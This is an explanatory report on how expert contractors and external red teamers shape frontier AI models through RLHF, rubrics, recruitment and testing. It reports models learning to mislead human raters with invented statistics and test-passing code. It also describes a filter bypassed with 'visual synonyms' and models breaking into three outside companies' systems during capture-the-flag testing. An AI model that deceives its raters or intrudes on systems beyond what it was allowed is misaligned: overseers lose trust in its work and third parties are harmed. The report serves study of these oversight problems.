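# Expert contractors and external red teamers as inputs to frontier AI models

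## Who the experts are and how their work reaches a model

Companies that build large AI models depend on two groups of people outside their regular staff. Expert contractors are professionals, such as doctors, lawyers, bankers or teachers, who are paid by the hour or task to write and grade the material from which a model learns how to answer. External red teamers are specialists who test a model for harmful or faulty behavior, usually before release, so that the developer can fix it. The name comes from military and computer-security exercises in which a "red team" plays the attacker. Both groups matter most at the few firms, including OpenAI and Anthropic, that build frontier models, the most capable systems of the day.

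Neither group is large, but because of how developers train models, the opinions of a few dozen people about what makes a good answer can shape the replies a model gives every user.

### What happens after the first training

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word or piece of a word in an enormous quantity of writing, much of it from the web. The resulting model can continue almost any document fluently, but predicting the next word on a web page is a different goal from doing what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) blames this mismatch for models that made up facts, produced abusive text or ignored instructions. Developers close the gap with further training, called post-training. The OpenAI model in that paper, InstructGPT, was a forerunner of ChatGPT. Its method is now several years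 old, but it shows most clearly where people contribute to training.

OpenAI hired 40 contractors based on a screening test. They first wrote the replies that a good assistant would give to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3, the company's large model at the time, to imitate those replies. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts.

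The researchers used the rankings to train a separate reward model, which predicts the answer a contractor would prefer by giving each answer a score, r. In the standard formulation, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to about 73% if A scores one point higher and about 88% if A scores two points higher. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the contractors' choices.

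The last step is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to produce answers that score higher. The 31,000 prompts that OpenAI used for this step had no human labels, because the reward model scored the answers in place of the contractors. If the contractors favored confident prose, for example, the reward model would pick up that preference and the language model would then learn to exploit it.

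In tests, the contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of the equally large GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Most of them had supplied training data, which could have biased their judgments, but contractors who had supplied none preferred InstructGPT about as often.

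A ranking shows which answer is better but not why. Developers have therefore added rubrics, which are weighted lists of what a good answer to a given prompt contains and avoids. A rubric for a legal brief might award points for citing the controlling precedent and subtract them for an invented citation. A model that scores answers is called a grader, whether it is a reward model trained on rankings or a general language model that applies a rubric line by line. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 feature from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (Phoenix), explains why rubrics are useful. A computer can run a program and check its output, so a model can practice writing software on its own. A financial analysis or an advertisement can't be checked this way, and AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write rubrics for such work.

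### What a contractor does and what a red teamer does

Tasha Kozak is a social worker in the public schools of Hillsborough County, Florida. On many evenings, according to El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei*, she logs on to Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals and places them on training projects for AI developers. Her team writes prompts based on fictional cases. In one, the model must write the social and developmental history of a primary-school pupil who needs an individualized education plan, using notes from interviews with the child and a parent, school records and a medical report. Other contractors review what the model writes. Kozak's team has 40 members, and she estimates that the whole project involves hundreds of people, perhaps more.

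凤凰网's feature describes a former content marketer, called by the pseudonym Katya, whose project combined most of the elements of post-training. Several hundred people made up questions a user might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail the criteria that made it ideal. Each task took hours, and reviewers then checked it. Her managers referred only to "the client", so she never learned whose model she was helping to train.

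Red teamers see a model at a later stage and look for different things. *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (OpenAI, 2024) defines red teaming as the structured use of people or AI to explore a new system's potential risks. OpenAI first brought in outside experts in early 2022, for the image generator DALL·E 2. Later, testers who talked to GPT-4o, a model that can hold a spoken conversation, found that it would sometimes imitate the user's own voice without being asked. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company then built safeguards against this behavior and automated tests that detect any departure from the preset voice.

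That discovery came from open-ended exploration. Other red teamers deliberately attack a model. Those who worked on DALL·E got past its filter against sexual images with "visual synonyms", requests for something innocent that looks like the forbidden thing. Some outside experts do a third job, which this report calls expert probing. They try a model on tasks from their own field and rate how capable it is, without attacking it. Before OpenAI released its o1 models, scientists assessed how well the models could write protocols for biological experiments. OpenAI needed scientists for this because an amateur could read such a protocol and not know whether it would work.

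Contractors' work and red teamers' work reach the model by different routes. Contractors' example answers and rankings go into the training data, and once they pass review, nobody has to decide whether to act on each one. A red teamer's report goes to the developer's staff, who must decide whether the behavior breaks an existing policy, whether to write a new one, and what, if anything, to change. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledged that outside testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable.

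### From forty contractors to a market in specialists

Early assistants relied heavily on generalists. Scale AI and Surge AI, two firms that supply training data, hired thousands of people to write what a helpful chatbot would say and to rate chatbots' answers. Since 2025, spending has shifted toward people with professional credentials.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, made the change abruptly. On September 12, 2025 it laid off at least 500 members of its data annotation team, the largest team in the company, according to a Business Insider report that Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok* relayed. The email to staff, which Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025) quoted, told them that xAI no longer needed "most generalist AI tutor positions". A day later the company announced that it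 would enlarge its team of specialist tutors tenfold, in fields such as finance and medicine. By March 2026 it was advertising for portfolio managers, traders and credit analysts, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026) reported.

In June 2026 Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported that xAI had stopped recruiting specialists. A longer version of the same report, Perfil's *xAI frena la contratación de especialistas para entrenar a Grok*, cited people inside the company who called the pause temporary and attributed it at least partly to an overloaded personnel department. Hundreds of tutors were still at work. xAI hires its own tutors, while its rivals mostly use contractors from outside firms, so its pause is weak evidence about demand in general.

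Demand grew at the outside firms. Mercor began in 2023 as a hiring platform for software engineers, then shifted to supplying professionals who could produce training data when AI developers kept asking for them. It paid experts about $2 million a day in January 2026, according to Angelo's *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’* (2026), and more than $4 million a day by August, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Investors valued the company at about $10 billion in October 2025 and at $20 billion in November 2026, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026).

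Two of Mercor's competitors are worth more. NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026) put Scale AI at around $29 billion, based on Meta's purchase of 49% of it in June 2025, and cited a Forbes estimate of roughly $24 billion for Surge AI. It also reported a claim by Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, that the company had $3 billion in annualized gross revenue. That figure and the daily payments come from Mercor, which had an incentive to impress investors, while the valuations at least reflect what outsiders paid.

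### Why developers want people who know the subject

Foody (2026), who sells specialized knowledge, argued in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for it compounds as models grow more capable. Ahmad and colleagues, who were buying such knowledge, similarly argued that the better a model reasons in a difficult field, the more red teamers have to know to judge whether its output is risky.

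*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides experimental support. The researchers trained two small open models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used to train InstructGPT, and asked people to check answers from before and after the training. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters from the freelance site Upwork, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to check each program and could run the code. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could count the raters' mistakes.

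| Task, and what the training rewarded | Raters' overall error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading; a reward model built on public votes between chatbots | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading; a reward model built on judgments of the same kind of task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming; a pass on two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

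Training raised the raters' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely made the answers more accurate. The trained reading model invented more convincing statistics and kept its arguments consistent, while the untrained one sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that still passed the few tests a rater had time to write. Laziness does not explain the result, since raters used the full three minutes on the reading task, spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's, and were paid more for correct verdicts.

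The experiment by Wen and colleagues showed that competent people in a hurry miss errors, and miss more of them once a model has trained on human approval. It did not prove that developers need experts because, as they noted, it did not compare raters of different skill. The programmers who served as raters were experienced in Python, the language of the test. The models, with 7 billion parameters, were also far weaker than those on sale in 2026, whose mistakes may be rarer and harder to see.

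One of the reading reward models was trained on judgments from evaluators who had no time limit. After a model was trained against it, raters still accepted wrong answers 24 percentage points more often, so giving evaluators more time did not solve the problem. When the researchers rewarded the true answer directly, the models misled people far less often. An expert therefore helps to the extent that their judgment is closer to the true answer than an ordinary rater's, which is hard to measure in fields where answers can't be checked automatically.

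### How narrow the pool is, and two questions about it

A pool here means all the people whose judgments feed a given dataset, test or decision. InstructGPT's pool was 40 contractors plus the researchers who instructed them. Pools have grown since. Mercor told Angelo that it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80% of them based in the United States. But they work on many separate projects, and the people who define good social work for one model may number a few hundred. Foody also claims to have built training data for every frontier developer. If that is even roughly true, competing chatbots draw on overlapping groups of experts, and a user who switches chatbots may encounter some of the same people's judgments.

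bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes these experts as corporate professionals affected by layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time workers with a side job in the evenings, and recent graduates with advanced degrees and poor prospects.

The experts in any such pool may not always report what they believe. Ahmad and colleagues list reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest among the benefits of outside testers, but they also warn that red teamers often have research interests or other stakes of their own, and that early access to a model may give them an advantage in research or business. An expert who hopes to be invited back may also report something slightly different from what he or she believes.

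The reports may not be representative. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their method fitted the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers, rather than to any broader idea of human values. OpenAI has also acknowledged that, although it uses outside experts, it still needs to bring in the public's views on how models should behave.

Raters can be honest without being representative of a wider population, and the reverse is also true. Forty contractors can report their preferences honestly and still represent only themselves, while a balanced panel of thousands will mislead if every member has the same reason to please the client. Hiring more people helps with the first problem but not the second. Honest raters can also be inaccurate. The raters in Wen and colleagues' study had every reason to give their true opinions, which were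 often wrong.

How much representation matters depends on what the expert is judging. Judging whether a biology protocol would work doesn't require a cross-section of the public. Kozak's material involves questions of both fact and value. A competent social worker can determine whether the model's history of a pupil leaves out something in the medical report. But how the history should describe a struggling parent is partly a matter of values, and 40 social workers might agree with one another about that and still see it differently from the families they write about.

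## How contractors and red teamers are chosen

How 40 social workers came to be on a project partly determines whether they see struggling parents as the rest of their profession does. They are not a random sample, because each had to hear about the work, apply, pass the screening and accept the terms. At every step the project may have lost people who would have judged the model's answers differently. Outside red teamers go through fewer steps, but the developer does more of the choosing.

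### From a job post to a paid project

Mercor, the company Kozak works through, publishes detailed instructions for its contractors, so readers can follow its process from start to finish.

Some applicants begin on LinkedIn, where certain Mercor listings have a quick application button. Mercor compares the applicant's profile and résumé with the job's requirements and emails strong matches a link to continue. Others hear about the work from someone who already does it, because Mercor pays for referrals. Under Mercor's *Expert Referral Program Terms and Conditions*, the referrer gets 20% of what the recruit earns, up to four times the hourly rate in the recruit's first contract. If a lawyer starts at $100 an hour, the person who referred her gets $20 for each hour she works, up to $400, which takes 20 hours. The cap is higher for better-paid specialists but also takes 20 hours to reach. Mercor's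 *Expert Interviewer* listing offered up to $960 per referral, which under the same rule corresponds to a job paying $240 an hour.

Mercor also suggests that referrers describe the work as consulting, because doctors, lawyers and senior professionals respond better to that. Referrers can upload their LinkedIn contacts, and software picks out likely candidates. They can also vouch for people they have worked or studied with, and the project's hiring team sees the endorsement. Recruiting this way is sensible, since a lawyer usually knows which of her colleagues are competent. But people tend to know others who went to the same schools, live in the same cities and think somewhat as they do, so the more a project relies on referrals, the less varied its contractors will probably be.

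Candidates then have a video interview with software, which usually takes about 20 minutes, according to Mercor's *AI Interview*. The software asks questions suited to the job, transcribes the answers and rates the candidate. The interview is in English unless Mercor specifies otherwise, and a candidate can retake it up to three times. Mercor calls it the "standard and only method for screening candidates" and doesn't offer a conversation with a person instead. According to Angelo, Mercor staff review the interview afterwards. Mercor also has contractors assess some interviews to improve its software, but says it never uses their feedback to make hiring decisions. It is therefore unclear how much human judgment goes into accepting or rejecting someone.

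This kind of interview favors people who speak English fluently and are comfortable talking to a camera. Mercor advises candidates to avoid long silences because the software may interrupt. Bianet reported that the interview systems at such firms measure filler words, pacing and words per minute. A surgeon who thinks before she speaks could do worse than a glib colleague. Mercor could check for this by comparing interview scores with the quality of people's later work, but outsiders don't have the data.

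Bianet also reported Mercor's claim that it accepts only 1% to 2% of applicants. At that rate, Mercor would have received 1.5 million to 3 million applications for the 30,000 contractors it hired in 2025, though from fewer people, since one person can apply for many jobs. A low acceptance rate doesn't show that Mercor chooses well, and Bianet found people with doctorates and long experience of AI work complaining on Reddit that they could see no pattern in who was accepted.

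Mercor checks documents after it has matched a candidate with a job. Its *ID Verification* requires a government identity document and a short selfie video, usually again for each new offer, and mentions a separate check of employment and education history. *Background Check* adds criminal records and, for some roles and places, sanctions lists, databases of professional discipline, and lawsuits for fraud or malpractice. Most of these checks take about a week, and according to *Project Onboarding* nobody may start work before clearing them. The checks should catch an impostor or a lawyer who has lost her license, but they don't measure skill, so Mercor has to judge that mainly from the résumé, the interview and any tests a particular project adds.

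Software also does much of the matching. A client can search the pool for, say, patent lawyers in Brazil, and Mercor's system ranks candidates by their résumés, interview transcripts and public profiles. Under Mercor's *Instant Work Offers*, contractors may receive an offer for a project they never applied for, because their earlier results meet its requirements. If two jobs require the same interview, the first result counts for both. This saves time, but one 20-minute interview can then determine a person's access to many projects. If the software underrates a certain kind of expert, it will exclude those experts from all of these projects.

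Mercor has published little about the people who pass its screening, except that 80% are based in the United States. Even there, at least some jobs aren't open to everyone in the relevant professions. The *Expert Interviewer* listing excluded foreigners on H-1B visas, which American employers use to hire skilled workers, and those on STEM OPT, which lets foreign graduates in science and engineering work for a limited time. Mercor's *Know great people?* advertises more than 100,000 experts and more than 192,000 filled roles. These totals indicate the size of the business, but not how many of the experts are nurses or bankers, how long they have practiced, or what they think.

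Other suppliers recruit from different groups. Handshake AI recruits students and graduates as well as professionals, and experts make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*. One developer that asks for "legal experts" could therefore get recent law graduates while another gets partners in law firms.

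### How OpenAI recruits red teamers

OpenAI used to choose its outside testers separately for each major release. In 2023 it set up a red-teaming network, a standing list of vetted experts it can call on for particular tests. Its open call accepted applications until December 1 of that year and listed 26 fields of interest, including chemistry, child safety, law, linguistics and steganography (hiding messages inside other material). Applicants didn't need experience with AI. Members might work as little as five hours a year, and OpenAI would pay them for the projects they took part in, under confidentiality agreements.

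In its call, OpenAI asked for applicants who had expertise in a relevant field, were "passionate about improving AI safety" and had no conflicts of interest. It also wanted diverse backgrounds, a wide geographic spread and people who spoke more than one language.

Most of these criteria widen the pool or raise its competence, but the one about passion selects people partly for their opinions. A toxicologist who knows a lot about poisons and thinks the danger from chatbots is exaggerated could be very useful to a developer, because she might explain that a frightening answer contains nothing that isn't in a library book. She is also less likely to think that an advertisement for people who care passionately about AI safety is meant for her. A pool without people like her may overstate some risks. OpenAI's wish to exclude conflicts of interest is easier to defend, although the call didn't define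 them, and Ahmad and colleagues later warned that red teamers often have stakes of their own.

Joining the network doesn't guarantee any testing work, because OpenAI picks members for each project according to what it calls the right fit. It told applicants not to expect to work on every new model, and said it would emphasize new perspectives in later campaigns.

The second choice is reasonable, since a test of biological risks needs biologists. But it gives the developer a power that outsiders can't easily monitor. The published material would look the same whether OpenAI stopped inviting testers because it needed other skills or because their reports were inconvenient. Nothing in the record suggests that it has done the latter. To check, outsiders would need at least the list of members and the dates each was invited.

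### What OpenAI has disclosed about its testers

OpenAI engaged more than 50 experts to examine GPT-4 before its 2023 release, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*, which covers the model's testing and risks. It chose them for their research or experience in areas of known risk. OpenAI acknowledged that this favored people with higher education or industry experience, and that the testers typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries such as the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. It said its selection had probably influenced how they probed the model's politics and values.

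Testers can have this influence without being prejudiced. Someone who follows American politics will ask a chatbot about abortion and gun control but may never think to ask how it describes caste in India or the status of Western Sahara. If no other tester asks either, any faults in those answers go unreported.

OpenAI used a larger and more varied pool to test GPT-4o in 2024. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports more than 100 external red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries. They worked from early March to late June in four phases of 10, 30, 65 and 65 people. The phases add up to 170 places, so some testers probably took part in more than one. Only the ten people in the first phase saw the earliest versions of the model.

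These numbers measure the pool's breadth but not its balance. A hundred testers could cover 29 countries with 72 Americans and one person from each of the other 28. Someone who left a country as a child might also count as having a "geographic background" there. The passage on outside testers gives no counts by country and doesn't describe the testers' education, which OpenAI had flagged as a bias a year earlier.

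OpenAI listed 26 self-reported fields of expertise for the GPT-4o testers. The 2023 open call listed the same fields in the same order, so applicants probably chose from a fixed menu that OpenAI later reprinted. If so, the list shows which fields at least one tester claimed, but not how many testers claimed each one.

Even so, the public knows more about these red teamers than about the people behind the training data. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*, a 2024 review of what OpenAI had published on GPT-4, lists the make-up of the people who contributed to the data as "not disclosed". OpenAI had cited competition and safety as its reasons for withholding details of how it built the dataset. Competition is a plausible reason to hide a supplier's name or the number of lawyers on a project, but it is harder to see what a rival would gain from learning that, for example, 70% of the contractors were under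 35.

### Why a bigger pool can stay lopsided

People decide whether to accept an invitation, and those who accept may think differently from those who don't. Statisticians call this self-selection, and its effect can be large.

Suppose a company invites 10,000 doctors to help train a medical chatbot. Half think the chatbot should suggest a likely diagnosis to a patient who describes symptoms, and half think it should only tell the patient to see a doctor. Supporters of a diagnosing chatbot are keener to work on one, so 6% of them accept the invitation, compared with 2% of opponents. The company gets 300 supporters and 100 opponents, so 75% of its pool supports a diagnosing chatbot even though the profession is evenly divided. If the pool's majority decides what a good answer contains, the chatbot will learn to diagnose.

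Hiring more doctors doesn't help. If the company invites 100,000, it gets 3,000 supporters and 1,000 opponents, so the share of supporters is still 75%. A random sample of 400 from an evenly divided profession would usually come within 5 percentage points of the true figure, and one of 4,000 within about 1.5 points. A larger pool reduces the error from chance but not the 25-point error from self-selection, though it may make people more confident in the result.

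If supporters make up a share p of the profession and accept three times as often as opponents, they make up 3p / (1 + 2p) of the pool.

| Supporters in the profession | Supporters in the pool |
|---|---|
| 10% | 25% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 80% | 92% |

With these acceptance rates, if a quarter of the profession holds a view, half the pool will hold it, and any more common view will have a majority. Only the ratio between the rates matters, so rates of 60% and 20% would give the same table.

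The company can't detect the problem from the acceptance rate. In the example, 4% of the invited doctors accept, but the rate would be the same if supporters and opponents were equally willing, and the pool would then match the profession. To tell the two situations apart, the company needs either an independent survey of doctors for comparison or some information about the people who refused, which it might get by paying a random sample of them to answer a few questions. Adjusting the pool for age, sex or country helps only to the extent that those characteristics correlate with the opinion.

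It could instead keep recruiting until it had equal numbers on both sides. But the few opponents who agree to train a diagnosing chatbot are probably the milder ones, so the strongest objections might still be missing.

Who chooses to take part doesn't matter when the question is unrelated to their reasons for joining, as with the biology protocols. The distortion is likely to be worst when experts decide what an AI system should be allowed to do, because their opinions about AI affect both their answers and their willingness to take part.

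### Why experts accept or refuse

The 6% and 2% figures are made up, and real ones are hard to find. Most of the available evidence is anecdotal. The most useful collection of anecdotes is a Wall Street Journal article on Mercor's recruits, which Mint republished.

The best-supported reason for joining is a lack of other work. Peter Valdes-Dapena, an automotive journalist for more than 20 years, lost his job in 2024, spent months sending out résumés without success, and found Mercor on LinkedIn. He now spends 20 to 30 hours a week criticizing AI-written news articles. Bianet's account of laid-off and underemployed professionals is consistent with his story. One contractor it interviewed, a communications specialist, turned to the work after her main client's budget shrank.

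Katie Williams, a former news and marketing worker who captions and rates videos for Mercor, told the Journal that her co-workers don't feel great about training AI but see few other options. The need for money therefore brings in people who dislike the technology, which may partly offset the tilt toward enthusiasts. But it could also produce a different tilt, because journalists without a newsroom or lawyers without enough clients may have different ideas about good work in their field than colleagues with secure jobs and no time for contract work.

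Not wanting to train one's own replacement is an obvious reason to refuse the work. Sara Kubik, a lawyer who does AI training during slow months, said that some people who approach her accuse her of helping AI to take jobs. Nobody seems to have counted how many experts refuse for this reason. News stories include plenty of mixed feelings but few refusals, because reporters mostly speak to people who took the work. Kubik doubts that AI will replace lawyers, which may be one reason she doesn't mind the work.

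Contract terms can also deter people. Laura Kittel, an academic, understood her Mercor contract to grant an unnamed client free use of her existing and future papers. When she tried to change it, an automated assistant replied that she could accept it as written or decline. Mercor says the clause covers only material that a contractor chooses to use in a project. Confidentiality might also deter scientists whose careers depend on publishing, since their work may stay secret indefinitely, but evidence on how many stay away is lacking.

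Interest in AI is the fourth candidate. OpenAI explicitly asked for a version of it. A Mercor spokeswoman told the Journal that many of its experts feel responsible for passing their knowledge on to the models, but Mercor needs recruits. Interest very likely makes some difference, but only a comparison of those who accept with those who refuse could show how much, and whether it outweighs the effect of reluctant recruits who need the money.

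### Several developers, one supplier

Because developers share suppliers, the same tilt can appear in several chatbots. Mercor's clients have included both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Journal's article. Foody wrote in November 2026 that the leading AI developers and Mercor's corporate customers use the same network of experts and the same evaluation methods. He presented this as an advantage because lessons from one group improve the work for the other. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reported that the company is also seeking clients among Chinese model developers. Bianet named Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as brokers that supply companies such as OpenAI and Meta. Those five brokers belong to four companies, because Scale AI owns Outlier and Surge owns DataAnnotation. Experts also move between firms. Kubik,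 for example, has worked for two AI-training companies besides Mercor.

Suppose a patient asks three chatbots the same question and trusts the answer because all three agree. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that the doctors who trained any one of them favored an outdated treatment. The chance that all three chatbots share the error is 0.1% if three independent groups of doctors trained them, but 10% if the same doctors trained all three. The real chance is somewhere in between, because rival developers commission separate projects and give their own instructions, and a firm with 100,000 experts can staff two projects with different people. Nobody outside these firms knows how often they do so.

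In cybersecurity testing, one supplier's mistake reached several developers. Irregular, an Israeli company, uses capture-the-flag exercises to test how well AI models can hack. In these exercises, the attacker must break into a practice system and find hidden data. In May 2026 a fault in the test environment gave Google's Gemini access to the internet. The model then broke into the systems of three outside companies by guessing passwords and using a public list of passwords, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. Google said that the model mistook the websites for part of the test and that it stopped in all three cases.

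Google's September announcement followed one from Meta, which disclosed in early August that one of its models had exploited a security flaw in another organization's systems (Maundrill, 2026, *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*). Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" by the independent tester. Irregular replied that the fault in the test environment was the same one Anthropic had disclosed the week before, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Meta says AI hacked another company's systems during testing*.

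Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that, after Google's announcement, Irregular confirmed that the breaches at Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI were all the same issue and that it had told the developers in late July. TechRadar's version of Irregular's statement links Google's case only to those at Anthropic and Meta. OpenAI attributed its own incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular, in which the test systems had a live internet connection while the models' instructions described a simulation.

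The four companies announced the breaches separately, which made it look as if four laboratories had independently lost control of four models. Constantin argued that a single badly configured test environment is a problem of managing a supplier. It is fair to count one failure rather than four, but that doesn't clear the developers, who chose the supplier and whose models did the hacking. Google says it learned of the May breach from Irregular about two months after it happened.

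The fault at Irregular was technical, so the case is only indirect evidence about shared opinions. But it does show that developers who hire the same outside firm are all exposed to its mistakes, even under separate contracts. A shared opinion would be harder to catch. Gemini's intrusions left traces in other companies' computers, whereas a blind spot shared by a few dozen rubric writers produces answers that look normal to them.

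## From an expert's rubric to a model's behavior

Blind spots like these get into a model through ordinary paid tasks. The Information's *Will DeepSeek Hurt Scale AI's Business Model?* printed a question OpenAI gave to biologists with doctorates. They had to compare the laboratory methods available before August 2024 for measuring how variants in human regulatory DNA affect gene activity, then recommend one for a team with thousands of variants to test and less than $50,000 to spend. According to someone who worked on the project, OpenAI paid at least 300 people $100 an hour for such answers, and each question took about two hours. The company used the answers to improve how its models handle similar questions from customers.

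A model can learn to imitate from good answers alone, but reinforcement learning also needs a way to score answers the expert has never seen, so experts write rubrics. In *PRBench* (2025), a collection of expert rubrics for law and finance, each criterion covers a single point and includes everything a grader needs to check it. Some criteria subtract points, for example for discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. Another expert then marks each criterion "agree" or "disagree".

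### How a grader scores an answer

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to test how well models handle conversations about health. It is not a set of training data, but training from rubrics uses nearly the same arithmetic, and HealthBench's is public.

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians produced 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. That averages 185 criteria per physician. The physicians came from 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). GPT-4.1 does all the grading.

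Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, set out the scoring rule. They work for a company that sells a medical assistant, so their product's scores deserve some suspicion, but the rule is easy to check. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. The grader decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is:

score = (points of all the criteria the answer meets) / (sum of all the positive points)

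A negative result counts as 0.

In one of their examples, a clinician describes a hemophilia patient whose joint won't stop bleeding and whose blood pressure is falling. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the clinician to call for help in the first sentence or two, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It takes away 10 for failing to direct the clinician to emergency help. The answer mentioned fluids but gave no dose and never said to call for help, an omission the rubric penalizes twice, presumably on purpose. It scored 7 − 10 = −3 out of a possible 25, which the rule raises to 0. Without the negative criterion, the same answer would have scored 28%.

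### When a weight decides the winner

Suppose a man writes that his chest has felt tight for an hour and asks what is wrong. An expert writes three criteria: +8 if the answer urges emergency care, +5 if it asks about his medication, and −6 if it states a diagnosis as certain. Answer A tells him that he is having a heart attack and must call an ambulance. Answer B asks what medication he takes and doesn't mention emergency care.

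| Penalty for a certain diagnosis | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 2/13 = 15% | 5/13 = 38% |
| −3 | 5/13 = 38% | 5/13 = 38% |
| −2 | 6/13 = 46% | 5/13 = 38% |

With the expert's penalty of −6, the answer that may leave a man with chest pain at home scores higher. If another expert set the penalty at −2, A would score higher. The two experts could agree on all three criteria and every medical fact in the case, and differ only on how bad it is for a chatbot to sound too sure.

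The expert who assigned the −6 would probably be dismayed to see B win. It's hard to foresee how several weights will combine for an answer nobody has written yet, and an expert paid by the task has little time to test combinations. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench because people wrote and weighted its criteria "without a transparent rationale" for ranking one element above another. The paper promotes a rival test that generates its rubrics automatically from medical guidelines. This method could establish whether a criterion is medically sound, but a guideline that recommends urgent referral doesn't specify whether that advice should earn 8 points or 4.

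### How a score changes the model

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a paper from Scale AI, describe a typical training loop. The model being trained, which had 7 billion parameters, writes 16 answers to the same prompt. A separate model judges each one against the prompt's rubric. An algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) then compares each answer with the other 15:

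advantage = (the answer's reward − the group's average reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes the answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The adjustment applies to the whole answer, including both good and bad sentences.

If A and B were the only two answers in the group, the average reward under the first expert's rubric would be 3.5/13 and the standard deviation 1.5/13. B's advantage would be +1 and A's −1. Under the second expert's rubric, A would get +1 and B −1. So a disagreement about one penalty reverses the direction in which this prompt pushes the model. The model also trains on thousands of other prompts, which will usually cancel out a single odd weight but not a preference that most of the rubric writers share.

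A rubric can only reward what the model already does sometimes. If none of the 16 answers urges emergency care, none earns the 8 points for doing so, and the model learns nothing from that criterion.

Scoring formulas vary, but less than it seems. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses one that gives credit for every fault an answer avoids and divides by all the points, positive and negative. With the first expert's weights, A would score 8/19 and B 11/19. Within a group, this formula only shifts and rescales the HealthBench scores, so GRPO computes the same advantages from either. The exception is an answer whose total is below zero, because HealthBench raises all such scores to 0. Training could then no longer distinguish a poor answer from a dangerous one.

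In this kind of training, the model learns nothing from a prompt when all its answers get the same reward, because every answer then equals the average and every advantage is zero. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how likely it is that every answer fails when the reward is pass or fail. If the model succeeds 10% of the time and writes eight answers, all eight fail with a probability of 0.9^8, or 43%. Rubrics give partial credit, so they can separate a near miss from a much worse answer.

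### A little expert time goes a long way

Bansal and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard wanted a model that rewrites a customer's question into a better search query. They had experts grade about 100 rewrites from 0 to 2 and explain each grade. The researchers condensed the explanations into four weighted criteria, gave these to a judge model, and checked its scores against expert grades it had not seen. Then they trained the query-writing model on 79,000 questions, with eight attempts at each, scored partly with these criteria. Two measures of search quality were up to 6% and 6.7% higher than with pass-or-fail rewards.

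The experiment is weaker evidence for the value of expert judgment than this suggests. The rest of the reward came from an automatic check of whether the search had found the answer. The questions also came from a public collection with known answers, whereas the experts' criteria are meant for fields without them.

Gunjal and colleagues tested how much it matters that experts write the rubrics themselves. They used conversations from HealthBench, which others had built as a test, setting aside 1,000 for evaluation and training on 3,500 of the rest.

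| What the researchers trained the model with | Score on the 1,000 held-out conversations |
|---|---|
| Rubrics that a model wrote after seeing a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubrics that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A judge model's mark from 1 to 10, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
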